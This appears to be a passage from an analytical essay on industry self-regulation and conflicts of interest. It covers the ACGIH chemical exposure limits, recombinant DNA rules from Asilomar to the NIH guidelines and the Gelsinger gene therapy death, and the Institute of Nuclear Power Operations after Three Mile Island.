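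Dow kept the animal results secret only briefly. In 1961 Torkelson published tests that showed effects at 100 ppm, and he recommended a limit of 50 ppm. Dow says it adopted that limit internally the same year. In 1965 a scientist at Esso urged the committee to adopt 50 ppm too, and the committee proposed the change.

Early in 1966 Stokinger went to Pittsburgh to discuss his proposals with 50 company representatives at the Industrial Hygiene Foundation, whose members were companies. They told him that industrial experience suggested 50 ppm might be too low. Torkelson, who had recommended 50 ppm in print, then suggested waiting for more experience, and the committee postponed the change.

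Because of this delay, the 1968 list still had 500 ppm, which became the federal limit in 1971. If the committee had adopted its own proposal in time, the first legal limit would have been ten times stricter.

In 1971 the committee cut its own figure to 200 ppm, relying on unpublished Dow findings of poor liver function in workers exposed to about 300 ppm. The secret letters could therefore lead to a lower limit as well as a higher one. They also showed that some Dow workers had breathed far more than the company's internal limit. From about this time, Torkelson had primary responsibility for the substance on the committee.

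Late in 1972 the manufacturers learned that an Italian researcher, Cesare Maltoni, had found liver and kidney cancers in animals exposed to 250 ppm of vinyl chloride. They did not mention this when they met government officials the following summer. The public heard of the danger in early 1974, after three workers at a B.F. Goodrich plant in Kentucky died. OSHA set a limit of 1 ppm later that year. Stokinger had publicly called it "irrational" for officials to say that no level had been shown to be safe, but the industry met the new limit and soon resumed its growth. The committee did not issue a new limit of its own until 1977. It chose 5 ppm, a tenth of a concentration that had caused tumours in animals, although it claimed traditionally to use safety factors of 100 to 1,000 for carcinogens.

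The asbestos limit was also slow to change. Arthur Vorwald, a committee member in the early 1950s, was assessing suspected cases of asbestos disease for companies, many of which faced compensation claims. Egilman and Reinert argue in *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value* that the limit was known to be inadequate when the committee first proposed it in the 1940s, yet ACGIH reissued it every year and did not change it until 1971.

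Industry experts sometimes urged caution, and the committee did not always follow their advice. In 1967 Kehoe privately urged Stokinger to drop the limits for tetraethyl lead and a similar petrol additive, both 0.075 milligrams per cubic metre, because he would not risk exposing men to that much. The committee announced that it was considering stricter limits. But on 1 April 1968 a DuPont employee reported that workers exposed to more than the existing limits had urinary lead "not significantly above a high normal". The committee met over the next two days and raised the limits to 0.10 and 0.15. Castleman and Ziem could find no letter from DuPont, and the report was apparently made by telephone.

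### Did the limits protect workers?

The *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, which had published the 1988 article, soon carried replies, including *On "Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values" by Castleman and Ziem* (1988), a comment from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Two former chairmen, Stokinger and Elkins, took opposite sides. Stokinger defended the list, saying that in more than 40 years there had been "no instance of serious health effects" where employers kept to the limits. Elkins hinted at "chicanery" by industry consultants.

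In *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) checked Stokinger's claim using the committee's own references. They collected the published studies of human exposure behind the 1976 limits and discarded any that lacked a clear measurement of exposure or a clear count of the people affected. That left 158 groups, typically of about ten people, exposed to 70 substances. They then repeated this for the 1986 limits, using only studies of people exposed at or below the limit.

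| | 1976 limits | 1986 limits |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed at or below the limit | 2,706 | 3,238 |
| People adversely affected | 464 (17%) | 463 (14%) |
| Correlation (*r*²) between exposure, as a multiple of the limit, and share affected | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| Correlation (*r*²) between the limit and the exposures studied | 0.26 | 0.61 |

About one person in six or seven had suffered an effect that the limit was supposed to prevent, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to protect "nearly all workers". In the 1976 data, how far exposure was above or below the limit predicted almost nothing about how many people would be affected, as measured by *r*², which runs from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. But the limits tended to match the exposures that researchers had found. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had mostly set limits at levels that industry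 was already achieving.

The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. A committee that relies on human studies will naturally set limits near the concentrations in those studies, because it has no human data on others. Very toxic chemicals are also likely to have both low limits and low exposures. The percentages need careful interpretation too, because many of the effects were irritation in volunteers, which Stokinger might not have called serious, and a single study of workers exposed to quartz supplied 233 of the 463 people affected in the 1986 data.

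For 28 substances, Roach and Rappaport compared the committee's stated purpose with what the original researchers had written. In 21 cases, those researchers had reported harm or irritation below the limit. For example, the limit for butyl alcohol was 50 ppm, but 25 ppm had irritated the eyes, nose and throat of most of the ten volunteers in the cited study. The limit for one mixture of chlorinated chemicals was ten times the concentration at which seven of 14 operators had developed chloracne, a skin disease. These results had been in print for decades, so poor access to company files cannot explain why the limits were so high. Stokinger had written in 1968 that industrial experience allowed "realistic" limits and avoided the large safety factors that led to "wasteful over-engineering".

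### The 1989 update and the court

In 1987, OSHA tried to update its outdated limits all at once. It argued that ACGIH's current list was the only readily available basis for a rule covering hundreds of chemicals. But the government had its own adviser, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which had a legal duty to recommend limits to OSHA. OSHA left NIOSH out of the project until NIOSH asked to take part in November 1987. The following spring, OSHA gave it six weeks to comment on the proposals. NIOSH submitted more than 4,000 pages to the hearings that summer, and OSHA issued the rule largely unchanged in January 1989.

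Robinson and colleagues went through those pages. NIOSH had argued that the limits for 98 substances gave too little protection, and had recommended its own limits for 50 of them. OSHA's limit was higher for all 50. The ratio of OSHA's limit to NIOSH's had a median of 2.5 and a mean of 71.4. A few extreme cases raised the mean, including some chromium compounds linked to cancer, which had the maximum ratio of 1,000. For MOCA, a DuPont product that the committee had assigned to Morgan, the ratio was 73.

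These ratios cover only the substances that NIOSH had objected to, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the list. Some of NIOSH's recommendations dated from the 1970s and were themselves out of date. But the comparison disproves OSHA's claim that it had no other source. OSHA also left out 42 substances for which NIOSH had recommendations, because ACGIH had never set a limit for them. The private committee therefore decided which chemicals the government would regulate, as well as how strictly.

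Unions challenged the new rule as too weak, and companies challenged the shortened procedure as illegal. In July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the rule because OSHA had not made separate findings on risk and feasibility for each of 428 substances. Congress had let OSHA adopt the 1968 limits without such findings, but OSHA now needed findings for each substance to replace them. OSHA did not try again, and in 2007 nearly all its limits still dated from 1968.

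### New rules and new enemies

ACGIH did respond to its critics. In 1993 Rappaport, who had helped to show that the limits were not thresholds, credited it with formal procedures to guard against conflicts of interest. Castleman and Ziem were unimpressed by these procedures, under which a member who suspected he had a conflict was to discuss it with the chair, and neither the member nor the chair had to tell the public. ACGIH had also refused to bar members from working on products of firms that paid them.

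ACGIH also removed the unpublished company letters from its new *Documentation*, leaving only published references. This would have been an improvement if the committee had reconsidered the limits that the letters supported. But for 85 per cent of the substances whose justifications ACGIH revised in 1991, the *Documentation* indicated that nobody had scrutinised the limit in the previous five years. With the letters removed, readers could no longer see which limits had depended on them.

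Companies had found the limits useful in court, where a manufacturer sued by an injured worker could argue that exposures had been below the TLV and that everyone had thought such levels safe. Lawyers call this the "TLV defence", and the idea is older than the list. In 1935 industrialists planning what became the Industrial Hygiene Foundation wanted approved standards for dust that would serve "as a defense against personal injury suits".

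From 2000, however, some companies began to attack ACGIH in court and in congressional hearings, and it had to set up a legal defence fund. Since 1983 OSHA had required chemical manufacturers to print the TLV on their products' safety sheets. Industry lawyers now wanted the TLV removed from the sheets, and in some cases they tried to stop ACGIH from issuing a limit at all. The Pump Handle suggests that companies feared workers would ask employers to meet the recommended levels. A commenter on its article, who claimed to have attended the 1983 proceedings, pointed out that some TLVs had become much stricter than the law. The TLV for silica was then a quarter of OSHA's limit.

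The committee's present rules keep companies at a greater distance. According to ACGIH's *Committees*, the board appoints the members, who may not discuss limits under development with stakeholders. Stokinger's practice of settling limits with industry by letter would break that rule. ISHN's *Defining the science of occupational and environmental health* reports that the committee now aims to rely on peer-reviewed literature and to follow a "balanced, unbiased and clearly-defined process". Yet ACGIH's page lists the members' degrees but not their past or present employers. One subcommittee chair is Gerald L. Kennedy Jr., apparently the toxicologist who drafted limits while working for DuPont.

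## Recombinant DNA: scientists who wrote the rules as companies formed

University biologists began restricting their own genetic engineering experiments in 1974, when very few companies used the technique. Some of these biologists acquired patents, shares and company posts while the rules were still changing. In the chemical industry, by contrast, Dow and DuPont had been selling chemicals for decades before their toxicologists joined the ACGIH committee.

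Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. When they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it each time it divides and may also use it to make a protein, such as human insulin.

### From one experiment to a moratorium

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. When Mertz described the plan on a summer course, her instructor telephoned Berg to object that a cancer-causing gene might spread from the bacterium to people. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Mertz gave up the project. Berg had seen no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter.

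The biologists' working habits gave some grounds for worry. In his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991), a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), recalls that many molecular biologists had little training in handling dangerous microbes. They drew up cultures by sucking on cotton-plugged glass tubes. In 1973 Berg had his staff's blood tested for antibodies to SV40. Everyone had them, though nobody had fallen ill.

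Some researchers thought the precautions would hold back research too much. At a meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale complained that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer. He argued that even five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives saved. No one has shown that a company was paying him to say this, and scientists can have a strong interest in weak rules because they want to get on with their work.

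Later that year, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) joined DNA from two plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria carry, and got bacteria to copy the result. They and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then did the same with a frog gene. Bacteria that could copy a frog gene could presumably copy the gene for a toxin or a human hormone. Scientists at a conference that June had already asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a panel.

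The panel published its letter on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new types of antibiotic resistance, and joining the genes of animal viruses to plasmids. It also asked NIH to appoint a committee to write guidelines and called for an international meeting. Cohen and Boyer also signed the letter.

### Who came to Asilomar

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. According to Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, about 150 people attended. Most were American scientists, but companies and government agencies also sent representatives, and 16 journalists came.

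The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had once taught Mertz. He belonged to a group which held that scientists alone should not decide who benefits from genetic engineering and who bears its risks. When one organiser asked him about hybrid organisms, Signer offered to talk about eugenics and the control of research instead, and the organisers did not invite him.

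David Baltimore, an MIT virologist and one of the organisers, told the opening session to leave out military uses of the technique and the genetic engineering of human beings, though one session did deal with law and social questions. The narrow agenda probably helped 150 people agree in three and a half days. It also let them avoid asking who would own the technique, a question some of them already had reason to consider.

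### Matching experiments to containment

Three working groups had prepared for the meeting, one each on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). They sorted experiments by how dangerous each seemed. The participants agreed that most work could resume if researchers put stronger barriers around the experiments that looked riskier.

Some of these barriers were physical, such as sealed cabinets. Others were biological. Researchers could use bacteria that needed nutrients rarely found in nature, or that sunlight and bile acids would kill, so that any that escaped would probably die. NIH later turned both ideas into fixed scales, which Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, an account by an NIH official, sets out:

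| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The normal practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through fitted gloves |
| EK1 | A harmless laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, with specified plasmids or viruses |
| EK2 and EK3 | Weakened forms of that strain, with data to show that they rarely survive outside |

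The rules banned some experiments and assigned each permitted one a level on both scales. Cloning human insulin DNA, for example, required a P4 laboratory.

Nobody had measured the risks, so the ranking depended heavily on what the participants feared. Because virologists suspected that animal DNA might contain dormant cancer viruses, the groups treated it as especially dangerous. Stanley Falkow, a member of the plasmid group, recalled that virologists' interests had dominated the discussion and complained that researchers working with bacteria got the strictest prohibitions.

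### Which ties existed in February 1975

In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported the frog-gene experiment and suggested that bacteria might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed patent licensing at Stanford, read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to apply for a patent. Reimers argued that universities shouldn't leave the profits from their research to private industry. Cohen submitted a description of the invention on 24 June, a month before the moratorium letter appeared with his name on it. Stanford applied for the patent in November, three months before Asilomar.

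Berg knew about the patent application. Morrow and Robert Helling, who had written papers with Cohen and Boyer, also knew, because Stanford's patent lawyer asked them to sign away any claim to be inventors. Both refused, and Morrow asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent work that NIH had mostly paid for.

On 10 February 1975, Reimers told a university administrator about a discussion of the patent application with the Stanford biochemists behind the moratorium. They were worried about how other scientists would view a university that sought a patent while telling them to "go slow". They discussed abandoning the application but did not do so. Cohen said he would not gain personally, and Stanford's lawyer gave the same assurance about both inventors.

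The organisers did not tell the Asilomar meeting about the patent application. Yi, citing Cobb's earlier history of genetics, reports that Berg feared the news would derail the discussion of safety. Helling asked Cohen about the application at the meeting, but Cohen refused to discuss it. A few others had evidently heard about it, because *Rolling Stone* described a man there hiding behind his hat like a newly arrested mobster, and Cohen later admitted that he was the man.

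Genentech, the company that Boyer founded to use the technique, did not yet exist. Boyer had thought about making hormones commercially as early as 1974, but he started the company with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson more than a year after Asilomar. Cohen did not join it, though he became a scientific adviser to Cetus, another Californian biotechnology firm. The dates line up as follows:

| Date | Safety rules | Commercial ties |
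|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | | Cohen submits the invention to Stanford's licensing office |
| July 1974 | Berg's panel publishes the moratorium letter | |
| November 1974 | | Stanford applies for the patent |
| February 1975 | Asilomar meeting | |
| March 1975 | | The patent office accepts most of the claims on methods |
| April 1976 | | Boyer and Swanson found Genentech |
| June 1976 | NIH issues its guidelines | |
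| September 1978 | | Genentech makes insulin in bacteria |
| December 1978 | NIH relaxes the guidelines | |

The known financial tie among the leading scientists at Asilomar was a pending patent that was expected to earn money for their universities. There is little sign that it weakened the rules. Cohen belonged to the plasmid group, whose own field received some of the toughest limits. The moratorium might in theory have protected a patent holder's lead over rivals, but it also stopped some of the antibiotic-resistance work in which Cohen specialised.

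The stronger complaint is that nobody had told most participants about the patent, so they could not judge for themselves whether it mattered. When someone raised it at a symposium at MIT in June 1976, some scientists accused Cohen of trying to control research on DNA cloning. He answered that the patent would make the work safer because Stanford would require licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. But Reimers had written in 1974 that patent rights were not the main safeguard against misuse.

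### The NIH guidelines and their committee

The NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) first met immediately after Asilomar. Its first 14 members were all scientists, and David Hogness, who had signed the moratorium letter, chaired the subcommittee that drafted the rules. The committee could only advise the NIH director, Fredrickson, who invited scientists and members of the public to comment on the draft in February 1976 before he made the final decision.

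Roy Curtiss, a prominent scientist in the field, criticized the draft. He pointed out that people might see researchers as having a vested interest in rules for their own experiments, and suggested that NIH consult a wider range of people. Other critics objected that the rules would not cover private research. Fredrickson nonetheless issued guidelines close to what the scientists had recommended. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* dates the guidelines' release to 23 June 1976.

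The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought that NIH should not regulate the field because it funded most of the research, which he called an irreconcilable conflict of interest. NIH did want the work to continue, but its funding also gave it a way to penalise researchers. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation. Fredrickson imposed penalties that affected Cline's existing grants and made it harder for him to win new ones for three years. A separate regulator with no grants to withhold would have needed a law to impose comparable penalties.

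NIH revised the rules in December 1978, lowering the containment level for most experiments and exempting the least risky. It also set up a procedure for later changes, with public notice at least 30 days before the committee considered them. The revision also expanded the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes, the environment or public health. Every university's local biosafety committee had to include two outsiders to represent the surrounding community. Fredrickson had doubted that lay members could fully assess the technique, but later supported including them.

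### The race for insulin

Boyer's company, Genentech, had investors by the time the guidelines came out. It had received $100,000 in venture capital by mid-1976 and used it for work on the insulin gene in his university laboratory. Howard Goodman, also at UCSF, and Walter Gilbert at Harvard ran competing projects.

In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory, began to clone the rat insulin gene with the plasmid pBR322, which he had got from Boyer's laboratory. He thought NIH had approved the plasmid and did not realise that it still needed certification. The UCSF scientists discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept studying the clones and showed that one contained insulin sequences. They eventually destroyed the successful clones.

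The scientists then published a paper in *Science* describing the same kind of work with a certified plasmid, pMB9. They had finished the reported experiment only three weeks after NIH certified pMB9, and some people suspected that they had not done it as described. It is not clear whether that suspicion was correct. There is better evidence that the laboratories had become careless about the rules. An observer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

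Goodman's laboratory belonged to a university and had to follow the guidelines, so the exemption for companies played no part in the breach. Competition was a more likely cause. Another UCSF scientist, David Martin, complained that capitalism had "tainted interpersonal relations" there. But scientists also compete for credit, and Ullrich's explanation that it was an honest mistake fits the start of the affair, though not the decision to continue.

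Boyer instead arranged in February 1977 for chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build an artificial insulin gene from its chemical parts. The guidelines imposed strict conditions on natural human DNA because an extract might contain unknown fragments, including virus genes. An artificial gene contained no such fragments, so Genentech could avoid the P4 laboratory that its rivals needed. One of the chemists, Arthur Riggs, later said that the controversy had led to the change of plan. Genentech gained from the exemption but hardly abused it, because the company had removed the hazard that the rule was meant to control.

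### Why companies could stay outside

The guidelines were conditions on federal grants, not laws. A university that broke them could lose its NIH money, but a company without NIH money faced no such penalty. Other federal agencies soon applied the same conditions to the research they funded. In 1977, an interagency committee recommended that Congress extend the rules to industry.

Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA that year, but neither chamber ever voted on one. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) blames the failure of Senator Edward Kennedy's proposal partly on animosity between two House committee chairmen. Biologists, including Cohen, also campaigned against legislation. In New York, Norton Zinder, who had served with Berg on the moratorium panel, and other biologists lobbied hard against a restrictive bill and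 persuaded the governor to veto it in 1977.

According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, lawmakers took no action on even a very mild 1980 bill. The bill would only have required companies and others outside the guidelines to notify the government of their work.

NIH invited companies to comply voluntarily with its guidelines. From January 1980, they could register experiments with NIH, ask it to certify new combinations of bacteria and plasmids, and have it check the membership of their biosafety committees. NIH promised to protect their trade secrets. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their committees. Some also submitted plans to grow bacteria in batches of more than 10 litres, which required special approval under the guidelines. NIH's advisory committee recommended approving the production of insulin, growth hormone, interferon and other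 products.

Talbot and Johnson, both writing at the time, describe companies' compliance with the guidelines as voluntary, although the National Library of Medicine states that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to follow them. Congress would have had little reason to debate those bills if companies had already been obliged to comply. Companies still had reasons to cooperate, since NIH approval could reassure neighbours and investors and might keep Congress from passing a law. It is harder to say how well they complied, because NIH had no equivalent way to punish a company that did not.

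Some local governments did make the rules compulsory. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* recounts that protesters at a hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1976 held up a sign reading "No recombination without representation!" The city halted P3 and P4 research for several months and appointed a review board. Its members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

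The board was the closest thing to an independent test of the scientists' rules. Its members had no stake in the technique and still reached much the same conclusions, which suggests that self-interest had not badly distorted the guidelines. They depended on experts for information, but those experts included both critics and supporters of the research.

Cambridge also helped to fill a gap that Asilomar had left. According to a summary by OODA Loop, the MIT historian Robin Scheffler argues that the Asilomar principles suited academic laboratories but not firms that made products. Standards for industry came later in the 1970s, first in Cambridge. The gap persisted elsewhere. Third World Network (2020), a campaign organisation, complained in a briefing that American companies without federal research money could still devise their own biosafety rules unless they handled certain listed pathogens.

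### The attempt to make the rules voluntary

By 1981 most experts thought they had overestimated the danger. Participants in a 1977 workshop had concluded that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Laboratories had made huge numbers of clones without any known harm. In April 1981, two members of the committee, Baltimore and the biologist Allan Campbell, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code of practice. Their plan would have lowered the containment levels for most experiments and abolished all penalties, but kept a list of prohibited experiments.

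Baltimore had a commercial tie by then. Volastra's company biography, *David Baltimore, PH.D*, says he was involved in forming the biotechnology firm Collaborative Genetics in the 1970s. It does not give the year, so he may not yet have had this tie at Asilomar. It is unclear whether Campbell, who worked at Stanford, had any company ties. Berg, who had helped found the biotechnology company DNAX in 1980, also supported the change. He believed experience had shown the risks to be remote or non-existent, though he warned that stressing the word "voluntary" would invite people to ignore the rules.

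The committee did not accept the plan as it stood:

1. In April 1981 it asked a working group to review the guidelines. The group decided that they should stay mandatory.
2. In September Baltimore offered a compromise between his plan and the group's advice. The committee amended it and published a version in December that replaced the prohibitions with warnings.
3. Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group, published an alternative three days later. It kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of certain experiments.
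4. In February 1982 the committee chose Gottesman's version by 17 votes to 3, and NIH adopted it that April.

The proposers' ties do not prove their argument wrong. Many scientists without companies also thought the rules excessive, and evidence since 1975 had increasingly supported that view. The vote may also have had less practical effect than it seems, because in July 1981 NIH had already exempted experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies. But the committee preserved both outside review and the possibility of punishment for the riskier experiments that remained. It could also defend its decision to the public more easily than the 1975 committee could have, because about a third of its members came from outside the laboratory sciences and its chair was a former congressman.

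### How common the ties became

Commercial ties were becoming normal. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that inventors could patent genetically engineered life forms. The Bayh-Dole Act, passed that year, encouraged universities to patent discoveries made with federal money. Between 1986 and 1995, American industry's annual spending on health research rose from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion, while federal spending rose from $6.8 billion to $13.4 billion.

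The social scientist Sheldon Krimsky, who had written an early history of the recombinant DNA controversy, worked with colleagues to identify academics who had formal ties to biotechnology companies between 1985 and 1988, such as seats on scientific advisory boards. They reported in 1991 that about 37 per cent of the National Academy of Sciences' members in biomedicine and genetics had such a tie. The true share was probably higher, because private companies did not have to publish the names of their advisers.

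Krimsky's count shows how much harder it had become to find experts with no financial stake. When the Academy chose Berg's panel in 1974, there was little industry for its members to join. If it had picked a similar panel from its own ranks in 1988, several members would probably have had ties to companies. But the count cannot show how many scientists with ties changed their advice because of them.

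### Fifty years of argument about Asilomar

Many scientists regard Asilomar as proof that they can govern themselves. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, defends this view in the foreword to Fredrickson's 2001 memoir. He argues that caution was sensible because nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the danger, and that it probably delayed research by no more than two or three years. He also thinks the scientists earned trust by raising the alarm before anyone had been hurt. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, likewise conclude from the history of the first guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves. Asilomar has since become a symbol, and AI researchers met there in 2017 to agree on principles.

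The absence of accidents supports this view less than it appears to, because if the technique was never very dangerous, almost any set of rules would have had a good safety record. Walters's argument about caution is better because it depends on what scientists knew in 1975. But scientists governed themselves alone only briefly, and much of what people admire about the system came from outside pressure. Within four years, NIH had added lay members to the committee, Cambridge had set up its own review, and Congress had threatened to legislate.

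The meeting's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 brought sharper criticism. Cobb objects that people often cite the meeting as an example of science regulating itself, while the usual account leaves out what his title calls "money and murder", meaning the commercial interest in the technique and its possible use in weapons. Baltimore had excluded weapons from the discussion, and the organisers had kept quiet about the patent. Cobb's criticism is therefore less about the containment rules than about the issues the scientists did not raise publicly.

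In a *Science* essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut argues that self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but eventually produces distrust. The years after Asilomar give him some support. Fredrickson describes half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety" after the meeting, with fights in town halls, Congress and the courts. But we can't know how the public would have reacted if the scientists had said nothing. If a newspaper had then broken the story, people might have been just as frightened, and angrier.

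Yi's history suggests a more modest criticism, which is that the blanket moratorium did nothing about the commercial motives already emerging. Berg's panel could have asked everyone who signed its letter to declare any patents or business plans. That would have taken almost no effort in 1974, when there were so few to declare.

### Gene therapy and the death of Jesse Gelsinger

In the 1980s the committee began reviewing experiments that put genes into human patients. It considered each proposal in public, whereas the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, did so in private. In the 1990s conflicts of interest became an issue for the committee itself. According to Pink Sheet's *RAC Ad Hoc Group Should Address Conflict of Interest Issues, Varmus Says*, NIH director Harold Varmus said in response to a letter from BIO, the industry's trade association, that a review group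 should examine members' potential conflicts.

In 1996 NIH director Harold Varmus tried to abolish the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. After scientists and others objected, NIH proposed to keep the committee but cut it from 25 members to 15 and end its power to approve individual gene-transfer experiments.

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder that stops the liver from clearing ammonia properly. Diet and drugs kept it under control. In September 1999 he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors infused him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene. He died four days later after a severe immune reaction.

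James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute and helped lead the research, had founded a company called Genovo and held shares in it. Genovo helped fund the institute in return for rights to the institute's discoveries. Federal rules left universities to manage their researchers' conflicts of interest, but this university also held shares in Genovo. The consent form stated that Wilson, the university and Genovo had a financial interest in a successful outcome, but not how large that interest was.

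Nobody has shown that Wilson's shares caused Gelsinger's death. The FDA's investigators found more direct failures, including that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients and had treated Gelsinger even though his ammonia level was above the trial's limit. But Wilson had the most influence over the research and stood to profit if it went well, which made it difficult to accept that these were only mistakes. Fredrickson, who had spent about half his time on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1978, predicted in his memoir that the death would bring stricter rules for all research on human subjects, especially on researchers' financial interests.

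## Nuclear power: operators inspecting one another after Three Mile Island

The industry ties of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) are public, unlike the size of the researchers' stake in the Pennsylvania gene therapy trial, which the consent form did not reveal. American electricity companies founded INPO in 1979, fund it, sit on its board and lend it many of the people who inspect their reactors. INPO has no legal power over these companies, yet scholars often cite it as an example of an industry policing itself well.

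On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College.

The Kemeny Commission blamed both the industry and its federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Time's *Energy* reported the commission's finding that the plant's training for control room operators had met the NRC's standards, but that those standards were "shallow". *TMI Lessons*, by the nuclear power advocate Devanney, quotes the commission's call for fundamental changes at the NRC and in the industry, "above all" in their attitudes. The *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three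 Mile Island* recommended strict federal standards, but warned that merely meeting them would not guarantee safety. The industry therefore also had to "set and police its own standards of excellence".

The utilities founded INPO that same year. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company that operates an American nuclear power plant has belonged to it ever since. In 2007 its board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. A separate council, made up mainly of outsiders, could only advise. INPO's budget that year was $81.6 million, mostly from members' dues. By comparison, the ACGIH committee set chemical limits in the late 1980s on about $30,000 a year.

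### How a plant evaluation works

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years against standards it develops with the industry. These standards often go beyond what the NRC requires.

A team has about 15 to 20 members. Some are permanent INPO staff, and others are on loan from utilities, typically for 18 to 24 months. Working engineers and reactor operators from other companies join for a single visit, along with an executive adviser and someone from the host utility. In 2006 the industry supplied more than 600 people for such short assignments. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) puts INPO's current staff at 300, plus about 60 on loan. Visitors who have recently run a similar control room are hard to fool, and they bring the host plant's better practices back to their own plants.

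The team studies the plant's data before visiting. On site, its members watch people at work in operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry, training and radiation protection. They also watch control room crews deal with simulated emergencies and, where they can, refuelling and start-ups. The team manager concentrates on the plant's leaders. The team also assesses "safety culture", meaning whether managers and staff put nuclear safety ahead of everything else.

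The utility then receives a report on what the plant does well and what it should improve. The utility must reply with specific corrective steps, which INPO adds to the final report and checks on later visits. At a closing meeting, the team also tells the utility's chief executive about suspicions that are too subjective to write down.

At the same meeting, the chief executive learns the plant's grade, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). INPO does not publish the grades, but Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes a compulsory meeting at which executives of poorly performing plants must explain the problems, and their plans for fixing them, to their peers. Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, said that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant in Michigan but knew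 less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio.

A poor evaluation can also cost a utility money. Most utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a company owned by its policyholders, who let it read their INPO reports. NEIL covers damage to a plant and the cost of buying replacement power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that a utility must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and that the evaluations affect its premiums.

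If a utility still refuses to act, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. By 2007 INPO had never had to suspend a utility. A suspended utility would have had trouble getting insurance.

### Why one plant's accident threatened every operator

In *Hostages of Each Other*, a study based on more than a hundred interviews, the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that companies paid for such inspections because they had learned from Three Mile Island that an accident at any plant could hurt them all. The public and the government did not distinguish carefully between good and bad operators, so an accident at the worst plant could bring new rules, delays and protests for the best one. To protect itself, a company now needed other operators to run their reactors well too.

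Later accidents support his argument. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, and Germany, thousands of miles away, sped up its exit from nuclear power.

A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to hide trouble. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose poor practices on both sides. According to Trout, the parties settled abruptly because other plant owners pressed them to avoid more bad publicity. Each company may also be tempted to spend less on safety and rely on the reputation that the others have paid for. Utilities wanted inspections because they shared a fate, but they still needed ways to punish a company that ignored the results.

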